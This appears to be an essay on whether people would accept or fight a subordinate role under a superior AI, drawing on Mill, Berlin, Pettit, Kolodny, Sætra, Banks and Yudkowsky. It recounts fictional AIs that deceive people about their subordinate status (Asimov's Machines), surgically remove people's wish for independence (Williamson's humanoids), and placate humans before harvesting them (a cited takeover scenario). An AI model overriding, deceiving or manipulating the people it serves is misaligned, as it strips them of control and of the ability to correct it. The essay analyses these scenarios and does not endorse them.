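# Human preferences about their social role under a superior AI, and when they would lead to conflict

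## What does it mean to hold a subordinate role under a superior AI?

A superior AI is an AI, or a group of AIs, that makes better decisions than people in nearly every field that matters for running a society. No such system runs a society today. Novelists, philosophers and AI researchers have long asked what would happen to people if one did, and much of that discussion is about extinction. But people might also survive, and even live well, in a subordinate role, which is a social position in which an AI has the final say over matters that people would otherwise settle themselves, or in which people rank below it. Whether people would accept that role or fight to leave it depends at least as much on them as on the AI.

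A subordinate role can take away both status and control, and people often don't distinguish between them. Status is the respect and rank a person or group has in the eyes of others. Control is making the decision oneself, whether or not the result is better. A retired judge keeps her status long after losing all control over verdicts. The owner of a failing corner shop controls everything in it but may get very little respect.

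A preference, unlike an opinion, is a ranking of options that guides what a person does when the choice comes up. If someone tells a pollster that people should always have the last word, but leaves every decision to whichever software is slightly quicker, his behavior is better evidence of what he prefers. A preference about a social role concerns the position itself, so a person has one if she would still care who decides after learning that the decision will be the same either way.

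Resistance is anything people do to escape a role or make it harder to impose, from working slowly to refusing as a group. Open conflict is the organised use of force by people against an AI or its supporters, or the reverse. A society can live with a good deal of resistance for generations without open conflict, so evidence that people would dislike a role or dodge its rules is not evidence that they would use force to resist it.

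### Four roles

A subordinate role under a superior AI can take several quite different forms. In one, people are governed. Suppose the residents of a town want to close a road to traffic. They collect signatures and argue their case, and the AI that writes the region's traffic code reads everything they send but keeps the road open. The residents have lost control, though nobody has insulted them or made them poorer, and they may be perfect equals among themselves. One of the twelve futures in *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, is like this. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it as "Benevolent Dictator", in which everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. The scenario assumes this approval, so it gives no reason to expect that real people would approve.

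A nurse who starts her shift with a list from an AI is one of the managed. The list tells her which patients to see, in what order and for how many minutes, and at the end of the day the AI gives her a score that her colleagues can see. She too has less control over her work, but her particular loss is status, because the AI is better at her job than she is and judges her in public.

The ward is a person whose AI provides for him and also decides what is good for him. For example, a man of seventy might want to climb a mountain alone. The AI pays for his house, his doctors and his holidays, but it will not let him go because it judges the risk of a fall too high. It may well be right, but he has still lost his independence, and he would have lost it even if the AI treated him courteously and never compared him with anyone else.

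The bystander has full control over his own life and no master to obey, but he isn't useful, because nothing important depends on what he does. A chemist in this role might spend six years on a problem that an AI could solve in an afternoon. He is free to publish the answer, but nobody is waiting for it. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which machines run a rich society and people do as they please, are the best-known picture of a whole population in this position.

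One person could hold all four roles at once, but the roles are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a vote on the traffic code would help the governed but would not change the chemist's position.

People already have rules for unequal relationships, and the rules vary by relationship. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) sorts the functions of human relationships into hierarchy, care, transaction and mating, and points out that what suits one partner may not suit the other: a boss may give an employee orders, but not the other way round. In this scheme, the nurse's position combines hierarchy with transaction, as any job does. The ward's position is mainly one of care, like a child's. The bystander has no obvious place in the scheme, which may be part of what is wrong with his position. The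 paper leaves open whether people would apply these rules to an AI, because an AI probably has no conscious experience and does not get tired. A nurse who takes orders from a head nurse without resentment might resent the same orders from a machine, or might find them easier to accept because they don't place another person above her. Experimenters have begun to test this by putting people under AI managers.

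The managed role already exists in an early form. Ride-hailing and delivery apps assign jobs to drivers, and software sets the pace in some warehouses. Researchers call this algorithmic management, in which software assigns, monitors, rates or pays workers in place of a human manager. Generative AI has more often been a tool that workers use themselves. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research up to September 2025 and found that traditional companies often changed their organisation very little after adopting it. In software development, AI shifted time from project management to technical work, which made the work more autonomous. AI agents have improved a great deal since that review, so it may understate how much they direct workers in 2026. Companies still choose the software's targets, so a driver who resents his app can blame the firm, whereas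 under a superior AI there might be no firm to blame.

### The central case

Suppose that an AI provides well for everyone. People are healthy and safe, they have good homes and enough money for what they like to do, and the AI intends to keep things that way. It also ranks people below itself. Its judgement prevails when it disagrees with them, its projects come before theirs, and people know all this.

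The most useful case to consider is one where people are well provided for but subordinate to the AI, because it separates objections to the role from objections to mistreatment, which usually occur together. If an AI starved people, they would resist it, but they would resist a human government that starved them just as hard, so their resistance wouldn't show whether they objected to being subordinate.

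*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) proposes eight moral principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold. Three of them together come close to describing the central case. In one, the AI treats people well in the hope that its own more capable successors will treat it well in turn. In another, it protects beings that may or may not be able to suffer, because wrongly ignoring their suffering would be the worse mistake. In the third, it puts its own needs above those of species it considers less sentient. Van Belle gives all three a "high" confidence level, but he acknowledges that these levels are subjective and that no empirical evidence supports the list. The list therefore establishes little about what an AI would do, but it does show that an AI could consistently care for people and rank them below itself, as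 people do with their dogs. Providing for people might also cost little for a system that controlled an economy many times larger than today's.

The objection to the role has a name, the status cost: what people lose by holding a subordinate role, apart from any material loss. The name is a little narrow, since the cost takes in lost control, independence and usefulness as well as lost rank. It is possible to be more exact about its size. Write *u*(*w*, *r*) for how good a life is, by the person's own lights, when she has material welfare *w* (health and safety included) and holds role *r*. Her status cost *c* is then the amount that satisfies

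*u*(*w*, subordinate) = *u*(*w* − *c*, self-governing).

*c* is the most welfare she would give up to live in a society where people decide for themselves. It is zero if she doesn't care about the role, and it could be negative if she finds decisions a burden.

But people would also lose some welfare by governing themselves, because by assumption they decide worse than the AI. Call this loss *L*. A person then prefers self-government only if *c* is greater than *L*, and *L* grows as the AI gets better at governing. An AI that governed only a little better than a good parliament could therefore provoke more discontent than one that cured every disease, even if people felt the slight equally in both cases. This comparison covers only two settled societies. It leaves out the transition from one to the other, and a war could reduce welfare by far more than *L*.

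In practice nobody could infer *c* directly from people's behaviour, because a person who gives up comfort to escape an AI's rule may be seeking safety. An imagined history in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates the difficulty. AI systems built to run companies become an oligarchy, and the people who accept its rule fight a world war against those who reject it, winning with the AIs' help. The survivors lead pleasant and entertaining lives under AI control, and many fall in love with AI systems whose purpose is to placate them. An observer at this point would think this was the central case. Meanwhile the AIs are building a robot economy that does not need people, and when it is ready they begin to harvest living things, including humans, for material and fuel. People do not foresee this because they no longer have the power to investigate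 security matters.

The scenario is fiction and proves nothing about what AIs would do. But it shows that a population without control cannot check whether its good treatment will last, so even someone who doesn't care about rank could have good reason to refuse the role. The central case makes the strong assumption that the treatment does last and that people believe it will, which makes it possible to consider the loss of status alone.

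### The simple argument for conflict

There is a short argument that even this comfortable arrangement would end in violence. It has four steps.

1. People want rank and control for their own sake, over and above the comforts that these bring.
2. These wants are stable. They would outlast a change in circumstances as large as this one, and people born under the AI would have them too.
3. A superior AI would deny people rank and control.
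4. People will therefore fight.

Each step of this argument can fail on its own, though many find the argument obvious. Perhaps people want control mainly because others so often misuse it, in which case a trustworthy AI would remove most of the reason for wanting it. Perhaps the wants are real in the first generation but fade by the third. The AI might also deny people less than the third step supposes. The bystander keeps control of his own life, and most of the rank that people compete for is rank among people, which an AI could leave alone. Chess players, for example, still care a great deal about their rating among other humans, after decades of programs that can beat all of them.

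The last step of the argument is the largest and has the least support. People can want something badly and never fight for it, particularly against an opponent that plans better than they do. The argument also doesn't establish whom they would fight. In the AI oligarchy scenario, the world war is between two groups of people, one of which has the AIs on its side.

An argument with several steps like this is also weaker than it feels. As an illustration, if each of four steps has an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole argument has only about a 41 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Even if one of the steps is false, conflict could still arise for another reason, such as fear of what the AI will do later.

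### Where the question came from

Novelists were the first to take up this question, long before computers existed. Three of their stories describe possibilities that the simple argument leaves out, though fiction isn't evidence of how people would behave, since an author can choose any ending.

In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country whose people have destroyed their advanced machinery. A professor had persuaded them that machines were evolving faster than humans and would one day supplant them. Yet he did not think people and machines would ever fight. He thought the change would come too gradually to offend anyone's sense of what they were owed, and that most people would accept any arrangement that gave them better food and clothing for less money. In effect, he granted the third step of the argument and denied the fourth. The Erewhonians do fight a civil war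 over machines, between machinists and anti-machinists, but before any machine has taken charge.

Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947) is about people who become the wards of robots. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town under a Prime Directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They work free of charge and soon put Underhill, who sells simpler robots, out of business. When he drives through a stop light in his distress, the officer who catches up with him is a humanoid. It explains, without punishing him, that driving is too dangerous for human beings, that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that police will be unnecessary once every person is under complete supervision. Underhill mutters that the humanoids seem to do everything better than men can. "Naturally we are superior," it replies, listing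 reasons that range from sharper senses to the single great brain that all the units share.

Underhill's anger in this scene comes mostly from his loss of status, since the humanoid is polite and right about his driving. Later he helps the humanoids' inventor attack the brain that directs them, and they fail. The humanoids operate on the inventor, who comes back without his memories and says he is happy. The peace at the end therefore depends on breaking the second step by force, because the humanoids remove the desire for independence instead of satisfying it. Williamson later traced the feeling of the story to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib for too long, and to his frustration with protectors he could not hate because he loved them.

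In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers called the Machines manage the economy of a world divided into four Regions. Small things have started to go wrong. A steel company is producing too much, and a canal is two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects the Society for Humanity, a small club of powerful factory heads and company directors who hate being what they call the Machine's office-boy. He thinks they are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their instructions, and he wants to outlaw the Society.

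The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him not to bother. The Machines learn from each act of disobedience, so they can predict how far an executive will depart from their advice and adjust it so that he still reaches the right result. She thinks the errors are deliberate. The Machines must not harm humanity, and humanity would suffer if it lost them, so they are easing their opponents out of positions where they could do damage. Nobody is badly hurt, and one man who loses his factory gets another job. The Machines also refuse to explain themselves, and Calvin guesses that the truth would make people unhappy and hurt their pride. Asimov's Machines thus treat the loss of status as a real harm and limit it by hiding people's subordinate role from them. That puts the story outside the central case, where people know their position.

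The losses in the story are also unequal. The men who resist used to give orders, while most of the population seems not to have noticed any change. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its future, Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war and economic forces it did not understand. This is the best reply in the story, but it is not quite good enough, because being ruined by a drought is different from having an authority overrule your decisions.

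## Why would people object to being ruled by a better judge?

### The case for accepting it

Susan Calvin defends the Machines by appealing to a rule that people follow in much of ordinary life, which is to let someone decide for you if they know better and mean you well. Patients mostly take the surgeon's advice, and passengers leave the flight path to the pilot. Philosophers since Plato have asked why government should be different.

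*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) asks this question about AI. Technocracy is rule by technical experts, and Sætra's argument for giving that role to AI has three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and that the first purpose of politics is to identify them. The second is that it should adopt the policies that best serve those values. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in some areas of science, engineering and economic management. It seems to follow that AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. Sætra did not think any AI in 2020 was capable of this, but wanted to know what would follow if one were.

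To set engineering questions aside, he imagines that a society finds a magical decision box of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it clearly beats human experts and makes no major errors that anyone can find, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He asks whether the society should use it.

The case for using the box goes beyond competence. People pursue private interests even when their job is to serve the public, and Sætra counts AI's lack of a morally corruptible nature as an advantage. A minister can take a bribe or favour her home town, but a machine with no interests of its own would have no reason to do either. This argument applies better to the box than to the AI in the central case, which puts its own projects first. That AI might be perfectly impartial among people and still favour itself over them.

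Sætra considers five objections. The first two are that people may need politics to live well, and that they may deny legitimacy (the right to rule, in the eyes of the ruled) to a government in which they take no part. The third is that perhaps machines should not make decisions that affect human welfare at all. The last two are that nobody can see how the AI reaches its decisions, and that nobody clearly answers for its mistakes. He replies mostly by comparing AI with existing governments, where few citizens make policy, software already helps decide who gets bail, and politicians don't understand their own economists' reasoning. He would hold the AI's makers or a human council responsible for its mistakes.

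He has some support on secrecy. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, which is about rule by algorithms, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only by causing breaches of the public's rights and obligations. The comparisons with existing government are less convincing. They show at most that AI rule need not be worse than what people tolerate now, and people who tolerate a remote bureaucracy may still object to a more complete version of it.

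The defence also depends on a division of labour in which people set the goals and the AI chooses the means. Sætra treats this as a precondition, along with a way for people to step in when the system fails. But the division is hard to maintain. In the town that wanted its road closed, everybody wanted both safe streets and short journeys, and they disagreed only about how much of one to give up for the other. If an AI decides that trade-off, it is in effect choosing the goal, and if the residents have to decide it for every road, they are governing again. Sætra accepts that technical questions are political, but he thinks people could keep control of the general direction.

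Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) raises a deeper objection to rule by the wise. The nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte had asked why people should allow free thinking in morals or politics when they do not allow it in chemistry. Berlin answers that the comparison assumes every real question about how to live has one true answer, and that all the true answers fit together. If values conflict and no fact determines how much of one is worth giving up for another, no judge can be better than anyone else at choosing between them. The objection has limits, because an AI could still know far more than the residents about what they would lose with each choice, though it could not tell them that they were mistaken to prefer the quiet street.

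Sætra leaves the loss of freedom outside the scope of his paper's defence, and the older objections to good despots start with that loss. In a later interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he advises against going "all out" on technocracy.

### Mill's passive people

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill discusses the same argument as a common saying, that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. He assumes for the sake of argument that the despot provides good laws, light and sensible taxes, and the best people in every post. He notes that this is a lot to assume, because the king would have to know in detail what every official in every district was doing, with only the same twenty-four hours a day as a labourer. A superior AI would not have this practical difficulty,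 but Mill's main argument doesn't depend on it.

Mill then supposes that this difficulty is overcome and the result is a ruler of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people." He asks what sort of people would grow up in such a country. Very few people think hard about something when their thinking can have no effect, so they would learn about public affairs only as a hobby. They would also care less about their country, because people come to care about a country by doing things for it. Once the ruler had met their material needs, they would turn to amusement and the decoration of private life. Mill expected such a nation to decline within a few generations and often to fall to a stronger despot or to a rougher people who had kept their energy.

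The end of this story doesn't apply to a superior AI, which could presumably defend the people in its care. Mill's evidence for the rest is poor, since it consists largely of ancient Greece and Rome and a Victorian stereotype of stagnant "Oriental" peoples. He probably underestimated how much effort people put into things of no practical use, such as singing in an amateur choir. His argument is more plausible if it is confined to politics, because hardly anyone would study a draft traffic code for pleasure after learning that no comment could change it.

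Even this narrower version is a problem for Sætra, who needs citizens to be able to set the direction of society and take over if the AI fails. Mill expects people to lose these abilities, and they would practise them less often the better the AI governed.

An AI that cared about people's character could deliberately leave them some decisions. Mill considers a similar arrangement, in which a despot allows a free press, lets towns run their own affairs and surrounds himself with elected councils, but keeps control of taxation and supreme authority. Public life would revive, but so would public opinion, and sooner or later a majority would oppose him. He could then give way and become a constitutional king rather than a despot, suppress the opposition, or accept "a permanent antagonism between the people and one man", which Mill thinks he would be bound to lose. Mill expects education to cause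 the same conflict, because whatever strengthens people's minds makes them want to use them. As an example, he notes that the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy had been to Jesuit schools.

Mill therefore predicts that a good despot who shuts people out of public affairs will make them too passive to resist, while one who gives them a share will eventually face demands for the rest. On this account, a kind AI that developed its subjects' abilities in this way would lead them to oppose its rule. Mill even thought that in an advanced country a good despotism did more harm than a bad one. He argued that nearly two generations of mild rule, begun under Augustus, had left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

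Mill's confidence that the people would win may not carry over to a superior AI. A king needs soldiers and tax collectors, and he has to recruit them from the people he rules. A superior AI might need neither. It would also make fewer of the blunders that turn majorities against governments. So Mill gives a reason to expect people to keep demanding self-government under a generous AI, but no good reason to expect them to get it.

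### Berlin and the wish for recognition

Mill worried about what people would become over several generations. In "The Search for Status", a section of his lecture, Berlin describes an injury they could feel immediately.

Berlin argues that people who complain that they are not free often want recognition rather than freedom. They want others to see them as somebody, and they hate being ignored, patronised or counted as a statistical unit. He says paternalism is an insult, and that this is why Kant called it the greatest despotism imaginable, even though a brutal tyrant seems worse than a benevolent one. The benevolent ruler treats his subjects as less than fully human, because he denies their right to run their own lives, even for purposes that are neither rational nor kind.

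Berlin says a person can want recognition so much that he would rather be "bullied and misgoverned" by a member of his own race or class, who at least sees him as a man and a rival, than be treated well by someone from a higher and remoter group. His example is the citizen of a newly independent Asian or African state who minds rudeness from his own officials less than he used to mind a just and gentle administrator from abroad. In the notation used earlier, such a person's status cost *c* is greater than *L*, the welfare he loses through worse government. Berlin offers this as an observation about his own time and does not try to measure it, so the history of foreign rule is a better test.

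Some of the insult would disappear if the ruler were an AI. No colonial governor could know millions of subjects individually, but an AI might know each person's history and wishes better than their friends do, so people would have little reason to feel like statistics. It still could not honestly treat them as rivals. Even if it truthfully told the residents that it had considered their arguments with care, they would know that its judgement would prevail if they disagreed.

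Berlin's theory is less clear about whether people would care what the AI thought of them. He holds that people can get the sense of being someone only from members of the society they feel they belong to. An AI is an outsider by that standard, so people can go on respecting one another as before, and its low opinion of them should hardly hurt. But the foreign administrator was an outsider too, and his subjects still minded. Perhaps they minded because he was a human being like them whose position implied that his people stood above theirs. If so, a machine might not provoke the same resentment.

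Berlin also allows that people will accept a ruler they can regard as their own. He has nations, parties and dictators in mind, but he writes of "somebody or something", which could include an AI. People might feel that an AI belonged to them if it spoke their language and their own parliament had installed it, but hate an identical system installed by a foreign company. In that case their reaction would depend more on who had installed the AI than on how well it governed.

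Berlin says that most of humanity has at most times been willing to give up individual liberty for security, prosperity, status or virtue. By his argument, people are likely to resist a ruler who offers them comfort but denies them recognition, and much less likely to resist one who offers both.

### A kind master is still a master

The republican tradition in political philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome, offers an objection that would apply even to an AI so tactful that nobody felt insulted. The tradition's central idea is domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will, even if it never does.

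*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) gives the current version. An agent interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it with another (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The agent dominates the person in that choice if it has the power to interfere more or less as it likes. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets her say what she wants at election time. In Pettit's terms, she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks by the employer's permission.

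Not every power of this kind amounts to domination of the person. Pettit is concerned with the basic liberties, the choices people in a given society need in order to flourish, such as where to live, what to say and whom to associate with. Under his "eyeball test", people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

A superior AI would fail the test, however kind it was. Pettit counts any system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He has human beings and organisations in mind, but his definition doesn't require an agent to be biological. Suppose the AI decides after all that the man of seventy may climb his mountain, because the view is worth the risk to him. He gets to climb, but he needed the AI's consent and will need it again next summer. Mill made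 the same point about his liberal despot, whose subjects could never forget that they had their freedom only by his permission and were "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master."

Pettit thinks that if an agent already has power over you, you have a ground for complaint however unlikely the agent is to use it. The philosopher Niko Kolodny challenges this by asking why people should care that a master treats them badly in some other possible world if he never will in this one. Pettit replies that the master's power is itself a fact about this world. He contrasts it with the possibility that some agent will one day gain power over you, which should worry you only in proportion to its likelihood.

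The central case is the hardest test of this answer. Nobody in it doubts that the good treatment will last, so the complaint has to rest on the power alone. The usual examples of masters and employers don't help much, because they do change their minds, and it is hard to imagine one who couldn't without still assuming some risk that he will. A better example might be a grown woman who lives in a flat owned by her devoted mother. She is quite sure that her mother will never evict her, yet many people in her position would still like a lease of their own. This suggests that people mind the power itself, but not that they mind it enough to fight over it.

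Pettit describes what is wrong with a relationship of domination, but he doesn't predict how people will behave in it, and he stresses that someone can be dominated without knowing or minding. In his theory, domination falls when the people subject to a power can control it, for example by contesting its decisions and having an equal influence on the rules it follows. The power's competence has little to do with it. An AI that governed worse but had to give way when citizens overruled it would dominate them less than one that never made a mistake and answered to nobody.

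### Can a machine make anyone inferior?

People dislike a low position partly because of power, but also because they dislike being beneath someone. Kolodny (2023) argues in *The Pecking Order* that this second concern drives political thought far more than philosophers recognise, and that it underlies the case for democracy and the rule of law as well as the usual objections to paternalism and corruption. He thinks each of us has a claim against inferiority, a claim not to stand below another person in a social hierarchy.

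As Pettit sets out the theory, a person can stand below someone in several ways. The other person may have power over you, have more power than you over third parties, or receive more regard than you for no good reason. The people in the relationship must also be aware of it. Some inequalities are harmless because other facts temper them. A head nurse gives orders on the ward, but her authority ends with the shift, a nurse who dislikes her can find another job, and each of them has one vote. Slavery and caste are the extreme cases because nothing tempers them.

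In his replies to critics, *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) restricts relations of inferiority and superiority to natural individuals. He regards ranking a person below a collective body as a kind of category mistake. It does sound odd to say that a woman is lower in rank than the state of Norway, even though Norway can put her in prison. If it is just as odd to say that she ranks below an AI, then a population ruled entirely by an AI might contain no inferiors, because all its members would be equally powerless.

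In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) build on this thought to argue that automated government can make people freer and more equal. They have in mind modest systems, such as red-light cameras and software that detects tax fraud, and they object to the discretion of human officials. In many places, police may search anyone they reasonably suspect, and because that standard is vague, courts often defer to the officer's view of what is reasonable. Whether someone is searched then depends on the officer's will. Sparks and Jayaram argue that a machine can't dominate anybody because it has no will. It also has no moods, never acts in bad faith, and gains no rank by applying the law.

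Sparks and Jayaram compare such systems with laws inherited from earlier generations. Nobody has dealings with the dead, so nobody is their social inferior. Kolodny himself has written favourably about being governed by their laws for this reason. A lottery is similar because it treats people as equals by giving none of them any influence.

Sparks and Jayaram admit that most people would feel uneasy if a machine sent them to prison, even if the sentence were perfectly just. They think this is because there is nobody to blame. A defendant can resent a human judge, and the judge may feel it. In a caste system, the lower castes are not supposed to blame the upper ones, which is part of what marks them as lower. A machine is beyond blame in a different way, because there is no one there to receive it. Sparks and Jayaram are not sure how much this matters, since society isn't a marriage and people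 can still criticise a machine's decisions.

Some philosophers would reject an earlier step in the argument, the claim that domination needs a will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Václav Havel's story of a grocer in communist Czechoslovakia who puts the regime's slogans in his shop window. His obedience extends the system's reach, yet it is hard to name any particular person who dominates him. If a whole system can dominate people, so could a network of cameras and software with no mind anywhere in it.

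But the argument has a more direct limit. Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge in a footnote that part of it would fail for a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will. A superior AI would very likely have one. A red-light camera protects drivers from the whims of the police because it can only apply a fixed rule. An AI that runs a society has to write the rules, revise them and handle cases that nobody foresaw. It would hold all the discretion that automation had taken away from thousands of officials, and on Pettit's account this would bring back domination. People would at least have somebody to blame again, though a superior AI might not care what they thought of it.

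The objection about inferiority is harder to apply to an AI than the one about domination, because an AI can have a will without being a natural individual. There are two main ways to argue that people would still be inferior.

One objection concerns the people behind the AI. Sætra himself says that putting AI in power also puts its makers in power, in a sense, and that most of them want to make a profit. Kolodny argues that if some people have more opportunity than others to shape the framework everyone lives under, they have power over the others, who can complain of inferiority. Even a framework that nobody controls can rank people against each other, as caste does. So an AI that answered some citizens' appeals before others', for no good reason, would rank people against each other whether or not it held a rank itself.

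This is a strong argument against any AI that a company or government could build and direct, but it gets weaker as the AI becomes more independent. In the central case, the AI overrules its makers as readily as anyone else, so people would have nobody behind it to resent. Sætra similarly says that no particular group would have a reason to object to the rule of the magical decision box, whose origin is unknown.

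The other way is to argue that an AI might count as a person. Kolodny's restriction is persuasive for states and companies because they are made up of people and are a different kind of thing from any one of them. A superior AI could be much more like an individual. It might talk with the nurse every day, remember her mistakes and do her job better than she does. If it were also conscious, the restriction could exclude it only because it isn't "natural", and that doesn't seem a strong enough reason. If scientists assembled a man atom by atom, exactly like one born in the usual way, and he became a duke, his servants would be as far beneath him as beneath any other duke.

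We don't know whether a superior AI would be conscious, but people could feel inferior to it either way. Kolodny traces the dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals, transformed by language and self-consciousness. A reaction that old probably responds to cues such as a confident voice, a public score or a decision that can't be appealed, all of which an AI could produce. In his theory, power that people only believe exists is enough to subordinate someone, and the weaker party can complete the relationship by submitting with fear or gratitude. The nurse would probably go home humiliated even if a philosopher told her she had made a category mistake, and what she did next would depend on that humiliation whether or not the philosopher was right.

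### What better performance would change

If the AI kept improving, objections about its results, such as error, favouritism and corruption, would disappear. People would also distrust it less, but some distrust would remain as long as they could not check its intentions.

Making the AI more skilled would not weaken Pettit's objection, because it would not give anyone control over the AI. Berlin's point about conflicting values would also stand. The wish for recognition would persist unless people came to see the AI as their own, which depends only partly on how well it performs. The complaint against the AI's makers would last as long as they could direct it.

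Other objections would grow stronger as the AI improves. Mill's would, because each improvement gives people less reason to learn how to govern themselves. The feeling of inferiority may also grow, since the gap between the nurse and the AI that scores her widens every year.

This complicates the comparison between *c* and *L*. If *c* stayed fixed while a better AI raised *L*, people would eventually prefer the AI's rule. But if a wider gap makes the subordinate role more humiliating, *c* rises too, and the outcome depends on which rises faster. The harm Mill described might never appear in *c*, because people who had grown up passive would not miss a public life they had never known.

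## Would people be content if they were provided for but not needed?

The bystander has no master, so most objections to a wise and kind ruler don't apply to this role. If the chemist in that role is unhappy, it is because nobody needs him. Whether many people would feel this way is a factual question, but novelists and philosophers have written more about it than researchers with data have.

### Life among the Minds

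The Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, has about thirty trillion people, most of whom live in enormous artificial habitats. AIs called Minds, far more capable than any human, run the habitats and the starships. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a society in which people live in good health for nearly four centuries, nothing is compulsory, and human labour is hard to tell apart from a hobby. The starships don't need a crew, so Banks describes the status of the humans on board as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites."

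Banks thought that people would still want to feel useful amid all this comfort. The narrator of *Consider Phlebas*, the first Culture novel, calls "the urge not to feel useless" the only desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within itself. In his notes, Banks writes that people hate to feel useless as well as exploited, and that a stable society has to give them both freedom and a sense of contributing. His main solution is Contact, the section of the Culture that deals with other civilisations and does good works among the less fortunate ones. Contact is small, so most people can feel only "vicariously useful" through it, much as football fans share in their team's victory.

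The Culture's people still have some political power. Any citizen can propose a vote on any issue, every human and conscious machine gets one vote, and machines usually carry out the result. Ships and habitats voted on whether to go to war, and a minority that disagreed declared itself neutral and split off. People can therefore influence major events even though their labour has no practical use. They have less influence on a starship, where even the most arrogant Minds at least pretend to listen when guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

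Banks also describes how the Culture handles people who want power over others. Most of them take up elaborate games, some in virtual realities so absorbing that a player can forget the real world. Some acquire their own starships, but Contact can follow them and stop them from making themselves emperor of a backward planet. Others leave for a society that offers the rewards they want, and lose the Culture's technology. Because this is fiction, it doesn't show that these measures would work. But Banks plausibly suggests that people would differ, and that most would need some reassurance while a few would need to be stopped.

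### Yudkowsky's objection to the Minds

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Amputation of Destiny*, argues that good works would not be enough. He points to C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children are supposed to defeat the White Witch with the help of Aslan, a magical lion, but Aslan defeats her and could have done so without them. Yudkowsky thinks the Minds reduce the Culture's humans to the same position.

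Yudkowsky then asks readers to compare two worlds with the same technology, health, wealth and freedom, only one of which contains Minds. He expects many people to prefer the world without them, where humans are still the main characters in their own history. In the earlier notation, this comparison sets *L*, the welfare people lose by governing themselves, to zero, so anyone with a status cost *c* above zero should choose the world without Minds. Even if every reader agreed with him, their agreement would show only that people mind being overshadowed, not that they would give up a cure for cancer to avoid it.

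Yudkowsky argues that humans need to be needed, and the Minds do not need them. Good works can't solve this problem permanently, because a society may run out of people to rescue, and the Minds could do the rescuing faster and better. He doubts that people could find meaning in "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash." He concludes that there are two acceptable choices: keep superintelligences out of the area of life where people make their own future, or create people with different emotions, who would not feel overshadowed. He would still like humans to grow gradually into Minds themselves.

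Yudkowsky would also prefer that the first superintelligence not be conscious, partly so that it doesn't take over humanity's role as the main character. That might make people feel less inferior, but it wouldn't make them useful, because a machine without consciousness could still solve the chemist's problem in an afternoon.

In the comments under the essay, the economist Robin Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was only stating his intuitions. Yudkowsky answered that, on the question of what people value for its own sake, he could do little more than describe the cases that bring out his preferences. This is a reasonable reply, but other readers had different preferences. One wrote that he would never be the main character anyway, so he didn't care who was. Another asked to be sent to the Culture and told anyone who found life there meaningless to modify themselves instead of him. People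 who comment on a blog about superintelligence are not a representative sample, but their disagreement shows that Yudkowsky's preference isn't universal.

Another commenter argued that humans need the Minds to protect them from one another. Power-seekers have destroyed many civilisations in pursuit of military glory, and the commenter thought only something like a Mind could reliably stop them. If so, a world without Minds would be less safe, and *L* would no longer be zero. This is a good reason to accept being a bystander, though it doesn't make people more useful.

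Another reply suggested that people might always have something to contribute, based on the economic theory of comparative advantage, which says that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at producing everything. A critic in the thread gave an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets from a unit of resources, while a human can make only one of either. If the Mind divides its resources equally, it produces 500 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, and a human helper can raise widget production to 501. A second Mind in place of the human would double both outputs. In the central case the AI supports people anyway, so the extra widget is a real gain, but it is hard to imagine anyone feeling needed because of it.

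The most promising reply came from a reader who recalled a scene in Banks's *Look to Windward*. A Mind, one of the novel's superintelligent AIs, tells a composer that it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. It insists that this takes nothing away from what he has done, and compares him to a climber who could have reached the summit by helicopter. Achievement does not depend on usefulness, since a person can be proud of a climb that helped nobody.

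### Would people fight out of boredom?

*The End of History and the Last Man* (Fukuyama, 1992) gives a reason to fear that some bystanders would become violent. Fukuyama takes from Plato the idea of *thymos*, the part of the soul that wants others to recognise its worth and becomes angry when they don't. Liberal democracy satisfies this want by recognising everyone as equal, but Fukuyama worries that some people want to be recognised as superior. He also worries that a person content with comfort and equality is what Nietzsche contemptuously called the "last man", and asks whether the fear of becoming one could lead people back to "bloody prestige battles, this time with modern weapons."

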